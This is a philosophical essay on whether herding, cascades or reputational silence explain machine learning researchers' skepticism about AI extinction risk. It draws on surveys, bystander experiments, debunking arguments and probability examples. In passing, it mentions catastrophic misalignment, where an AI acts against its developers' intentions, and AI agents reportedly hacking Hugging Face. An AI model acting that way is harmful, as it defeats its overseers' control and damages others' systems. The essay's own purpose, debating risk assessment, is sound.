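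The Distraction Argument and the Argument from Human Frailty also have little bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. They are mainly about where to spend effort, and someone could accept both while thinking extinction quite likely. A herding diagnosis is wrong about some of the people who make these arguments if it counts them all as skeptics about the danger.

### Timidity or a stricter standard of evidence

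The second premise, that herding diagnoses don't address the skeptics' reasons, is too sweeping. A version of the diagnosis posted on a web forum in 2023 mixed explanations of researchers' calm with criticisms of their reasoning. Some of its claims were purely psychological, such as that researchers wait for somebody else to react first, and that they can discuss extinction calmly because it feels as remote as a myth. But it also compared preparing for AI to planning a toll bridge, where the planner should assume light traffic when estimating revenue and heavy trucks when deciding how strong to build it. Researchers who predict modest effects from AI because modesty sounds scientific, and then prepare only for modest effects, are like a planner who builds the bridge only strong enough for light traffic. This is an objection to how they reason, and it would apply even if no researcher had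 ever feared embarrassment.

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also attributes dismissal of the danger to a mistake. He thinks many people dismiss it because they find a rogue artificial superintelligence implausible, when the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. A skeptic who reasoned this way would learn from Nielsen which step to reconsider or defend.

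A reader who replied to the 2023 diagnosis offered a rival explanation for its purely psychological parts. The reader suggested that many machine learning researchers doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. On this account, they avoid extreme predictions because they don't think the argument gives them evidence for one, not because they are afraid of making one.

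In surveys, many researchers give a substantial probability of catastrophe, yet people in the field talk as if nothing were wrong. The diagnosis relied on this mismatch, but the reader answered that a survey response may not reflect anything the researcher stably believes. Early in the COVID pandemic, many experts said there was no evidence that masks worked, and didn't recommend them. They had at least considered that masks might help, so one could fault them for deciding too cautiously. On the reader's account, many machine learning researchers don't treat extinction as a possibility, because they see nothing that counts as evidence for it.

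Narayanan and Kapoor openly defend a strict standard for probability estimates. They argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers have, or a precise model, such as poker players have, and that estimates of AI catastrophe have neither. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

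The comparison explains how the uncertainty about AI might end, but not how to act until it does. A 2% chance of an impact is a reason to do something, if only to keep measuring, even though the chance might turn out to be zero. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research on the risks and adopt measures that would help whichever view of AI is right. They oppose limiting who may build powerful systems, because they think this would concentrate power and make failures worse. A concerned researcher may think this is far too little, but that is a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty, and calling Narayanan and Kapoor timid wouldn't support his side.

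Either timidity or strict standards could make a researcher decline to talk about extinction, say that forecasting isn't a scientist's job, and steer the conversation back to this year's systems. Two of the habits on the 2022 list of evasions, refusing to forecast and calling it irresponsible to raise the matter, are what a sincere believer in strict standards would do. People who infer fear from such behavior alone have not ruled out strict standards as the cause.

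A researcher who rejects abstract arguments for danger but accepts equally abstract arguments for safety isn't applying a strict standard of evidence. LeCun argues that machines won't seek control because engineers have no reason to build in the desire. That argument is abstract too, so a researcher who finds it convincing can't dismiss the opposing argument merely for lack of data. Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent. They are equally critical of forecasts of sudden economic transformation, objecting that a high score on the bar exam is very weak evidence that AI can practice law. They also decline to attach a probability to their own scenario.

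Even a researcher who applies the standard evenly may have adopted it through herding. A student whose supervisors laugh at thought experiments will probably learn to distrust them. But a concerned researcher who points this out still has to show that the standard is wrong for this subject. He might cite Krueger's point that no safe experiment could settle the matter. That argument would be just as good if the student had arrived at the standard alone.

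### Good reasons with bad histories

The third premise, that a reason's quality doesn't depend on why anyone holds it, is true of any single argument. But an essay that gives arguments can also appeal to opinion. Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers would refuse to stop all AI research or outlaw the chips it runs on, and infer that these researchers recognize, at some level, that extinction is a distant prospect. The inference relies on the researchers' attitudes as evidence about AI, so a herding diagnosis is a fair reply to it.

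Herding can also affect which arguments people make. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that AI researchers have herded around popular ideas throughout the field's history, and that for decades they sidelined neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. The arguments against neural networks were not weaker because they were popular. But so few people worked on neural networks that the lack of a reply to an argument was weaker evidence than usual that the argument was sound. If researchers today herd around skepticism, the same applies to skeptical arguments that nobody in the field has challenged. Readers should still judge each argument on its merits, but they have more reason to look for replies outside the field.

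This concedes only a little to the diagnosis. It gives people a reason to look for counterarguments, but anyone who stops before finding them is still open to the charge of evasion.

### A refutation already in print

Concerned researchers can answer that they looked for errors in the skeptics' arguments long ago. They have published books and papers arguing that AI is dangerous and replying to common objections. Lewis's rule doesn't require people to repeat a proof every time they explain why someone made a mistake. An astronomer can discuss why people believe the Earth is flat without first proving that it is round.

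The defense is sound in principle, but it works only for objections that someone has already refuted. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book on the danger, can't have answered a 2025 essay except where the essay repeats an older argument. Anyone who cites earlier work to excuse a diagnosis should be able to say which skeptical argument that work answers and where.

Narayanan and Kapoor have received direct replies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect very rapid progress, disputes six of their essay's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that institutions adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious harm, since most software for tasks such as predicting crime still uses decades-old statistical techniques. The reply argues that they looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads.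 It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt AI. It adds that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries, and that AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could gather experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current systems need, and future systems may need less. It also responds to the objection that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, arguing that the same is true of size, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person.

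*AI is not normal technology* raises another objection to the logic of *AI as Normal Technology*, accepting that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

A concerned researcher who found these replies convincing could fairly say that he had not skipped the argument, but they don't settle it. The analogy with size shows that a vague concept can still be useful, but not that a system far more intelligent than people would be able to take power from them, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The AI Futures Project describes its biggest disagreement with them as "paradigmatic" because it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make their calculations irrelevant. It calls its entire body of work the strongest response it can offer, so anyone who relies on this refutation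 relies largely on its forecasts.

Skeptics also keep publishing. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and an August 2026 essay with early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The second bears directly on whether AI will soon improve itself. Its evidence might go out of date quickly, but a refutation from 2025 can't have addressed it. The defense therefore needs renewing whenever skeptics make a new argument, and a concerned researcher who last read them in 2023 can't assume that it still applies to him.

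### Whether disputed reasoning can count against a dissenter

Suppose he has kept up, and thinks the skeptics are wrong. He still has to decide whether the disagreement of competent people should change his mind. The philosopher David Christensen has defended a principle for such cases, usually called independence. When you assess how reliable someone's opinion is, to decide whether their disagreement should change yours, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion.

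Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first can't dismiss her friend's answer by reasoning that the share is $43, so he must have made a mistake. If that were allowed, she could dismiss anyone who disagreed with her, however reliable they were. But she could give his answer less weight if she noticed that he had drunk a bottle of wine, because she can know that without relying on her own sum.

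Under Independence, a concerned researcher can say that a skeptic has a financial interest in AI, or has admitted to following his colleagues, since neither claim presupposes that AI is dangerous. Independence could also allow a herding diagnosis, because evidence that researchers copy one another can come from studying researchers. It would not allow everything in the 2022 diagnosis. Proponents counted "change will come gradually" as an evasion partly because they thought the gradual picture could not be defended in discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that point, so it can't be a neutral reason for distrusting them.

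The principle is harder to apply when people disagree about nearly everything relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If a researcher worried about AI risk set aside his views on superintelligence, the pace of adoption and whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction, he would have little left to judge Narayanan and Kapoor by. He could consider their training and how their past predictions turned out, but he couldn't call them biased merely because their conclusions seem far too calm to him.

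Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, is more permissive. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he argues that bias typically involves departing systematically from some norm, such as accuracy. You may therefore need a view about what is correct before you can tell who is biased. You can discover that a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy by weighing something whose weight you know. Likewise, if you have good reason to think an AI catastrophe is quite likely, and a group of experts keeps calling the risk negligible, your view of the evidence gives you a reason to suspect that they are biased toward underestimating it.

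On Kelly's position, a concerned researcher can weigh the skeptics' arguments, conclude that they fail, and infer that something is probably biasing the skeptics because their errors run in one direction. He has to weigh the arguments first, as Lewis demanded. The inference doesn't tell him what the bias is, since herding, pride in one's own work and an ill-suited standard of evidence could all push estimates the same way. He also can't cite the bias as further proof that the skeptics are wrong, because he inferred it from their being wrong.

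Skeptics may reason the same way. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, they have grounds to suspect that safety researchers lean toward alarm. The side that has misread the evidence will find its accusation as convincing as the other side finds its own. Christensen's principle guards against this, but it also rules out some true accusations.

Some criticisms of a dissenter satisfy both philosophers. For example, the AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor took their evidence about adoption from unusually cautious institutions. This objection alleges a bias, because such a sample would make AI seem to spread more slowly than it does. A reader can check the sample without first deciding whether AI is dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer by finding less cautious institutions that also adopted AI slowly.

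## Whether the diagnosis can be tested

An accusation of bias is worth making only if it could turn out to be false. The AI Futures Project's complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's sample meets that condition. Critics say the herding diagnosis doesn't, because its proponents can explain anything a skeptic does as herding.

### Explaining the critics away

The philosopher Karl Popper made the same complaint in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he attacked the sociology of knowledge, which traces people's opinions to their place in society. Marxists already put an opponent's disagreement down to his class, and psychoanalysts put it down to repression. Popper thought that the sociologist Karl Mannheim had turned the same kind of argument into a discipline. Anyone who argues this way can't lose, since they can treat any objection as further evidence of the objector's bias. Mannheim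 thought intellectuals were the people best able to rise above their social position, and Popper playfully turned the method on its inventors by pointing out how well that idea served intellectuals' own interests.

Philosophy Now's *Is Science an Ideology* describes Popper's Marxist, who explains away each piece of contrary evidence and remains sure that communism will win. Popper took this habit as the mark of pseudoscience. But scientists do something similar when they ignore awkward results or add auxiliary hypotheses to save a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. This was a respectable way to save Newton's theory because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet in a specific place,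 where they might have found nothing.

Proponents of a herding diagnosis can add hypotheses too, as long as each one has a comparable risk of being proved wrong. If they call a skeptic's published argument a rationalization, they should be able to say what he would have written if he had been sincere.

Morrow argues in *Conjectures without refutations* that Popper badly misunderstood Mannheim and that the two had more in common than Popper's criticisms suggest. That may clear Mannheim, but the criticisms still apply to anyone who does argue in the way Popper described.

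Philosophers who study pseudoscience have since sorted these maneuvers by where they come from. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief. After a failed experiment, for example, a believer in telepathy might say the wrong people had volunteered. A defense mechanism is part of the belief itself. If the belief includes the claim that telepathy fades whenever doubters are watching, believers should expect it to fail in front of doubters.

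A loose herding diagnosis is hard to refute. It is a theory about why people resist a conclusion, so their resistance seems to confirm it. If a researcher keeps quiet about extinction, then publishes an essay calling the danger imaginary, and later signs a letter warning of it, a proponent can find signs of herding at every step.

Elementary probability rules this out. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the researcher is herding and a 50% chance that he has weighed the arguments and found them weak. You expect him to keep quiet with probability 80% if he is herding and 40% if he isn't. If he does keep quiet, the probability that he is herding rises to about 67%. If he publishes his reasons instead, it falls to 25%. You had a 60% chance of seeing silence and a 40% chance of seeing an essay, and the average of the two results, weighted by those chances, is the 50% you started with.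 This holds for any hypothesis H and any observation E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A researcher's silence can count as evidence for the diagnosis only if speaking up would count against it. Counting both as support is an error in probability, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

Yudkowsky's story about the conference panel meets this standard better than it first appears to. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he writes that the panelists should have had two-year predictions "queued up and ready to go". If they had promptly listed feats that nobody could achieve in two years, that would have counted against him. But silence was also fairly likely on other explanations, one of which Yudkowsky supplies himself. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present, and the panelists knew that if they named something too easy, he would have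 his company do it. People with a good model of progress might hesitate in front of that audience.

Yudkowsky also makes a claim that is much easier to check than one about what panelists were feeling on a stage. He thinks experts who place AGI decades away are mostly judging by how hard the work feels with this year's tools, and he says he has never read an attempt by any of them to correct for this. One published attempt would be a counterexample.

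### The same suspicion among the worried

Concerned researchers have had this argument about one of their own forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Bio Anchors. She used comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Her central estimate for when such an AI would arrive was in the 2050s. That later came to look much too late, and people discussed where she had gone wrong. One possible explanation was a single wrong input, her estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

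A reader in that discussion offered another explanation, that social pressure might have more or less settled the answer beforehand. If Cotra had got the rate of algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader suspected the same of a report in which Joe Carlsmith, another researcher worried about AI, put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 5%. The reader meant that both had reasoned toward a comfortable answer, as most people do most of the time, not that either had been dishonest.

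The reader's evidence was that both of them later revised their estimates in the direction opinion around them had moved. Cotra had written that her revisions came largely from thinking and talking with people, not from events in the world. But the reader admitted that "the social pressure hypothesis is worryingly difficult to properly falsify."

The two sides could check whether Cotra had room to adjust her forecast, since social pressure can't shape a forecast that has no adjustable parts. A defender of Cotra pointed out that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, so she had little freedom to pick a convenient figure. The reader replied that she later shortened her forecast by making about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have had other numbers to adjust. This only established that she had the opportunity to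 bend her forecast, and the defender was right that you can say that about anyone who makes a claim. Another participant had often tried discounting people's claims by guessing at their motives, and had found it easy to justify and actively misleading.

The pressure in question would have made worried people sound more moderate, so the episode isn't direct evidence about skeptics. But it suggests that the same suspicion would be hard to check in their case. Anyone could count the adjustable parts of Cotra's model because she had published it, but a researcher who dismisses a colleague's mention of extinction gives others no model to inspect.

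### What each mechanism leads one to expect

The diagnosis can be tested once its proponents say which process they mean. Cascades, reputational silence and pluralistic ignorance should each produce different evidence, and so should informed disagreement, in which skeptics have weighed the arguments and found them weak.

| Where to look | Informational cascade | Reputational silence | Pluralistic ignorance | Informed disagreement |
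|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named against anonymous opinions | Much the same | More worry in anonymous answers | Most people worried in anonymous answers, few in named ones | Much the same |
| Guesses about colleagues' views | Roughly right, though people overrate how many colleagues studied the question themselves | Too low a guess at the number of worried colleagues | Most people are worried and think that most colleagues are not | Roughly right |
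| Junior against secure researchers | People follow whoever spoke before them, whether or not their jobs are secure | Juniors hide more | Both keep quiet, because both think they are alone | Little difference between equally informed people |
| Reading the arguments | Opinions move toward whichever side argues better | The people hiding worry were worried already, so little changes | Little changes, for the same reason | Little changes, because people knew the arguments |
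| One respected defector | Colleagues change their minds, even without a new argument | Some who were already worried say so | Many who were already worried say so, and quickly | Few change their minds unless the defector brings new evidence |

Anonymous polls can't detect a cascade. People in a cascade believe what they say, so they will give a pollster the same answer they give their colleagues, and so will people who have studied the arguments and rejected them. If a poll finds no hidden worry, that is evidence against the claim that machine learning researchers seem calm because they are afraid to voice concern, but not against the claim that they are deferring to their colleagues.

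The effect of a single defection can help distinguish herding from independent agreement. In the earlier example, researchers announce their verdicts in turn, and all say "safe" once the first two have said it. Even after a hundred have spoken, only the first two verdicts carry any information. Now suppose a respected researcher publishes her own study pointing to danger. It cancels one of those two verdicts, leaving one in favor of safety. The next researcher whose private study points to danger has only that one verdict against his own, so he can go by his own evidence again. A nearly unanimous field might therefore lose its consensus after a single defection. If the hundred had each reported an independent study, and two-thirds of the studies pointed to safety, one more study pointing to danger would make almost no difference.

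A reading experiment would also separate them. Investigators could give half of a group of skeptics the best available case that AI is dangerous, give the other half the best case that it is safe, and ask everyone's opinion some months later. People who had only copied their colleagues should shift toward whichever case they read, while people who had already weighed both cases should hardly change their views. Giving everyone only the case for danger would be a weaker test, since some would report more worry just because they could tell what the investigators hoped to hear.

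The row on seniority needs careful interpretation, because senior researchers differ from students in more than job security. They know more, they remember more failed predictions, and many have spent decades on work they would hate to think of as dangerous. A finding that professors worry less than students, or more, would therefore be weak evidence about herding by itself. A better test would compare each group's anonymous answers with its named ones. If fear for their careers affects what researchers say, the difference should be larger among students.

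If researchers gave the same answers anonymously and under their names, guessed their colleagues' views correctly, hardly changed their own views after reading new arguments, and ignored defectors who had nothing new to offer, none of the three mechanisms would explain their skepticism and the diagnosis would fail. A proponent who then said the herding must be too subtle to measure would be shielding the diagnosis from refutation, the kind of move Popper criticized.

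### The room filling with smoke

Psychologists have shown experimentally that the presence of other people can keep someone from reacting to a sign of danger. Yudkowsky built his essay on an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while something that looked like smoke came into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending to be calm. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when it grew thick enough to make them cough.

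Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups without actors. If company made no difference and each student had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one student would have done so in about 98% of groups of three (1 − 0.25³).

Grace (2021), who has surveyed machine learning researchers for the organization AI Impacts, accepts much of Yudkowsky's essay but doubts that this experiment supports the lesson he draws about AI. The result with the actors doesn't surprise or trouble her, because people in groups normally share information and partly defer to one another, and two calm companions are some evidence that nothing is wrong. Someone surrounded by actors who claimed to have thought about AGI and found it harmless would probably stop worrying about it, and she thinks that would be fine. The actors were misleading the student, but his response was sensible. On this reading,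 the 10% result is evidence of deference, and we can learn little from it about embarrassment.

The groups of three real students are harder to dismiss, since nobody had told any of them to act calm. Grace answers that a difference between groups and individuals doesn't show which is making the mistake. If three people each doubt that the smoke is alarming, they have more evidence together than one person does, and may be right to stay put when one person alone would be right to go and check. Perhaps people overreact when alone and company calms them. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that did nothing were right that there was no fire. People might behave differently in a real emergency, but nobody can run an experiment to find out.

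Even conclusive proof that social influence shapes researchers' views of AI risk would not show whether it makes those views more or less accurate. Suppose machine learning researchers who worked in isolation were much more worried than those in large departments. Yudkowsky might say that the departments were suppressing a justified fear. A skeptic could reply that isolated people get carried away by frightening arguments that colleagues would have talked them out of.

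Grace also questions whether embarrassment kept the students in their seats. Those who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

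The experimenters didn't believe this last claim, because they had put some students in company and left others alone, and the two groups behaved very differently. That comparison justified concluding that other people had affected the students, even though the students denied it. A concerned researcher who tells a skeptic that his stated reasons aren't his real ones is making the same sort of claim, but without a comparison group of similar researchers who formed their opinions alone. As the smoke experiment shows, the skeptic's denial doesn't prove that he is free of influence, but the researcher needs some evidence against it before dismissing it.

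Another of the psychologists' experiments suggests that more than embarrassment is involved. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students overhear what seemed to be someone having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed either that nobody else could hear it or that one or four other people could. Students who thought others were listening took longer to report it. They couldn't see the others, so they couldn't have been copying their calm, and Grace points out that they were also arguably safe from being judged. Darley and Latané attribute the delay to people feeling less personal responsibility when somebody else might act.

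Something similar may happen in AI, and the table has no column for it. A researcher could be worried about extinction and free to say so, yet do nothing because he assumes the safety team is dealing with it. He would express his worry in an anonymous poll but never mention it at work, so a proponent of the reputational silence explanation would count him as afraid to speak.

Grace at first found the idea of shame about fear convincing because she recognized it in herself. During the pandemic, she was embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator when others weren't. She then listed other things that feel hard in the same way but wouldn't make her look frightened, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation in front of the class, or leaving a room full of people to collect hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. She concluded that most of the pressure is probably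 against standing out in any way, although she guesses that people face somewhat more pressure against showing fear than in favor of it.

The pressure to herd will always push AI researchers toward calm if they mainly hate to look frightened, but toward whatever their colleagues already say if they mainly hate to stand out. In the second case, the skeptic may be the one who keeps quiet at a company where most people talk about catastrophe.

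Grace suggests a way to distinguish between two of these explanations. A student in the smoky room could say, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if he stays because he doesn't want to look scared, but easier if he stays because walking out seems to tell everyone else to follow and he would look foolish if they didn't. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier. One could test AI researchers similarly by asking whether they would rather tell a colleague "I worry about this more than I probably should" or "we should all be worrying about this".

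Grace also rejects the idea that people are unable to act until an alarm sounds. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing, and participants who sat among calm actors stayed put anyway. She thinks that outside the laboratory, people ask whether others can smell something, go to look, and become more or less concerned as they compare impressions. In the 1970s, a few biologists began to worry about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concern grew, despite opposition from colleagues, until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. Grace knows of no single event that made the concern respectable.

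According to Grace, the first person to dissent matters more than those who come later. She cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines, and many participants went along with them. When one actor gave the right answer, the participant gave it too, and was friendly toward that actor afterward. If AI researchers are like this, the first respected colleague in a department to voice alarm should free many others to speak, and the fifth should free very few. If their skepticism is informed disagreement, each colleague's influence should depend on whether they have something new to say, regardless of the order in which they speak.

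### What researchers tell pollsters

No one has put machine learning researchers through anything like the smoke experiment. The nearest thing is a survey, which they answer without their colleagues watching, and by that measure many have been concerned for years. Grace reports that in a large survey of machine learning experts she ran with others before 2021, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found the same median, and the mean was more than three times the median.

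A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave a figure of 5% or more. The much higher mean shows that some gave very large figures. Neither result fits a profession that dismisses the danger, and Grace treats the median as evidence that most machine learning authors already agree that there is a serious risk.

The conference panelists and the survey respondents were mostly different people answering different questions, so the contrast between the panels' calm and these numbers doesn't show that researchers are hiding their fears. Someone who writes down 5% in a survey and never mentions it at work may be afraid of his colleagues, but he may also think that 5% is too rough a guess to be worth announcing, or that his colleagues have heard it before. If people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it, the results would also overstate the worry in the field.

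Pollsters could measure how much researchers are hiding by asking comparable groups the same question, one anonymously and one by name. They could also try a technique that political scientists use for opinions people are embarrassed to admit. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, perhaps "AI could plausibly cause human extinction". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, then about 40% agree with the added statement, and nobody has had to admit it. If only 25% agree when asked by name, the 15-point difference is an estimate of how many hide their view to protect their reputation.

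Testing for pluralistic ignorance requires a different question, about what respondents think their colleagues believe. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language, for their own opinions on disputed questions and their guesses about how others would answer. Some guesses were badly wrong. For example, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve the field's practical problems. A survey can therefore detect when a research community is mistaken about its own opinions.

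36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is a large minority, but pluralistic ignorance requires a majority who privately agree, regardless of what anyone guessed about their colleagues' views. Some of the 36% may well have kept quiet about their view at work. They may also have thought the disaster plausible but very unlikely, or had in mind one that would kill many millions without ending humanity.

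The surveys are therefore evidence against the most dramatic version of the diagnosis, in which nearly everyone in machine learning was secretly alarmed. They are consistent with a worried minority that kept quiet. They provide almost no evidence about cascades, the version that would most undermine the skeptics' sincere opinions.

### Why the shift since 2023 doesn't settle it

Prominent researchers talk about extinction far more openly in 2026 than they did before 2023. Proponents of the diagnosis can say they expected this, because if fear or imitation had been holding researchers back, others would follow once a few respected people spoke up. Skeptics of the diagnosis can say that researchers changed their minds because AI improved. Within a few years, language models went from making mistakes in simple counting to winning mathematics competitions, which gave people who had called human-level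 AI remote good reason to reconsider.

Alarming results and prominent defections have come at about the same time, because alarming results are part of what makes people defect. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and began warning about the technology. In 2026, AI agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. A researcher who became worried in the summer of 2023 could have been responding to GPT-4, to Hinton, or to Hinton's account of what GPT-4 implied.

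The surveys offer weak evidence for reputational silence over a cascade. The median was about 5% in the survey that Grace describes and 5% again in 2023, although public discussion had changed a great deal in between. This is what one would expect if researchers' opinions had stayed much the same while they became readier to voice them. But the questions in the two surveys were worded differently, and people who are unsure tend to pick round numbers like 5%. Opinions at either end of the range could also have moved a long way without shifting the median.

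Cotra and Carlsmith, by contrast, both revised their estimates before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which changed the general mood more than any earlier system had. Conversation can evidently change careful people's estimates before the most conspicuous evidence appears. But people pass on arguments as well as attitudes in conversation, so this doesn't show that Cotra and Carlsmith were following a crowd.

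Comparing groups of researchers might help more than comparing years. Hinton's former students and collaborators saw the same AI systems in 2023 as other senior researchers. If they were more likely to become worried than equally well-informed people who had never worked with him, the new systems alone couldn't explain the difference. They might have been following a man they admired, or they might have heard his reasons in more detail than anyone else. An investigator could ask them to state those reasons.

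It would be even more informative if a respected researcher who had been warning of catastrophe became a skeptic while AI was improving quickly. If many colleagues followed but couldn't name a new argument, progress in AI would be an unlikely cause, because it would have made them more worried. Their shift would be good evidence of herding in machine learning, though among researchers who had been worried about AI risk.

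## How much a true diagnosis should change what one believes

Suppose the herding diagnosis passed all these tests, and most machine learning researchers are calm about AI because their colleagues are, or sound calm because sounding worried would hurt them. Anyone who was reassured by that calm then has to decide how much to change her mind.

### What a debunking argument can establish

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. The philosopher Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments two premises and a conclusion. Applied to machine learning, they are:

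- *Causal premise:* Skeptics believe that AI will not cause a catastrophe because their colleagues believe it.
- *Epistemic premise:* Copying colleagues does not track the truth about AI.
- *Conclusion:* Skeptics are not justified in believing that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

One of Kahane's examples is a person who flips a coin to decide what to believe. Another is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. Neither process has any connection with whether the resulting belief is true.

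A debunking argument can show only that a belief is unjustified. Kahane calls such arguments "purely negative", because showing that people have no good reason to believe something doesn't justify believing the opposite. At most, it makes the opposite belief better supported by comparison.

He also makes the causal premise hard to satisfy, because the influence has to leave no room for anything that does track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. Suppose a student first dismissed the danger because her supervisor laughed at it, then spent a year reading both sides and found reasons that now sustain her view. The laugh explains why she first dismissed the danger, but not why she still does. A proponent of the diagnosis would have to show that the laugh also determined which reasons she found convincing.

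The epistemic premise is doubtful if the mechanism is an informational cascade. In the earlier example, each researcher's private study gets the answer right two times in three, and everyone copies the first two verdicts if they match. If danger and safety were initially equally likely, two matching verdicts are right 80% of the time, well above chance, and so is everyone who copies them. The researchers are not wrong to copy, but an outsider would be wrong to think that a hundred agreeing researchers must be more reliable than two.

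The argument has to be different when a researcher hides her fears to protect her reputation, because she has no belief in safety to debunk. Instead, outsiders have less reason to believe that she was unworried.

### Losing a reason without gaining the opposite one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a case that philosophers often use to discuss higher-order evidence. Aisha is flying a small plane, reads her gauges, and calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

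Many philosophers think the pilot should now be much less confident that she has enough fuel. But she shouldn't become confident that she will run out, since pilots at her altitude aren't wrong more often than right.

The risk of hypoxia is a reason for Aisha to doubt her calculation, but not for someone on the ground who does the same calculation from the same readings. Likewise, if a herding diagnosis is true, a skeptic who copied his colleagues has reason to doubt his own view, and so does an outsider who relied on him. But the diagnosis gives no such reason to someone who has worked through Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and checked its steps.

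Some philosophers say Aisha should remain as confident as before that she has enough fuel. Defenders of the steadfast view say she should follow the gauges, which do support her answer, and dismiss the worry about her reasoning. Level-splitters say she should keep this belief while also believing that she may have reasoned badly. Critics reply that setting off across the Pacific on that basis would be reckless.

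On either view, a skeptic who had judged the evidence about AI correctly could keep his opinion even after learning that his field was prone to herding. This doesn't help an outsider who relies on what researchers say, because she has no other evidence to use if their statements are less informative than she thought.

### An example with invented numbers

Probability theory can show how much support herding removes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

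Suppose a researcher has a 0.6 probability of being privately concerned if the risk is serious and a 0.2 probability if it isn't. Private opinions are then informative but far from infallible. Unconcerned researchers always dismiss the risk in public. Concerned researchers also dismiss it with probability r, to protect their reputations, and otherwise voice their concern.

If the risk is serious, a researcher will dismiss it with probability 0.4 + 0.6r, which equals 1 − 0.6(1 − r). If it isn't, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2r, or 1 − 0.2(1 − r). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a single dismissal multiplies the odds that the risk is serious:

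(1 − 0.6(1 − r)) / (1 − 0.2(1 − r))

An outsider who starts at even odds and hears ten independent dismissals would end up here:

| Probability that a concerned researcher dismisses the risk (r) | Likelihood ratio of one dismissal | Probability of serious risk after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 40% |

Ten dismissals nearly settle the matter if everyone is candid, but they barely change an observer's belief if nine in ten concerned researchers hide their view.

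As r rises, the ratio approaches 1 but never exceeds it. At r = 1, every researcher dismisses the risk regardless of what they think, so a dismissal is no evidence either way. Herding therefore weakens the skeptics' testimony without turning it into evidence of danger. An outsider who put the chance of serious risk at 1% before hearing from any researchers should return to 1% if she learns that all their dismissals were worthless as evidence.

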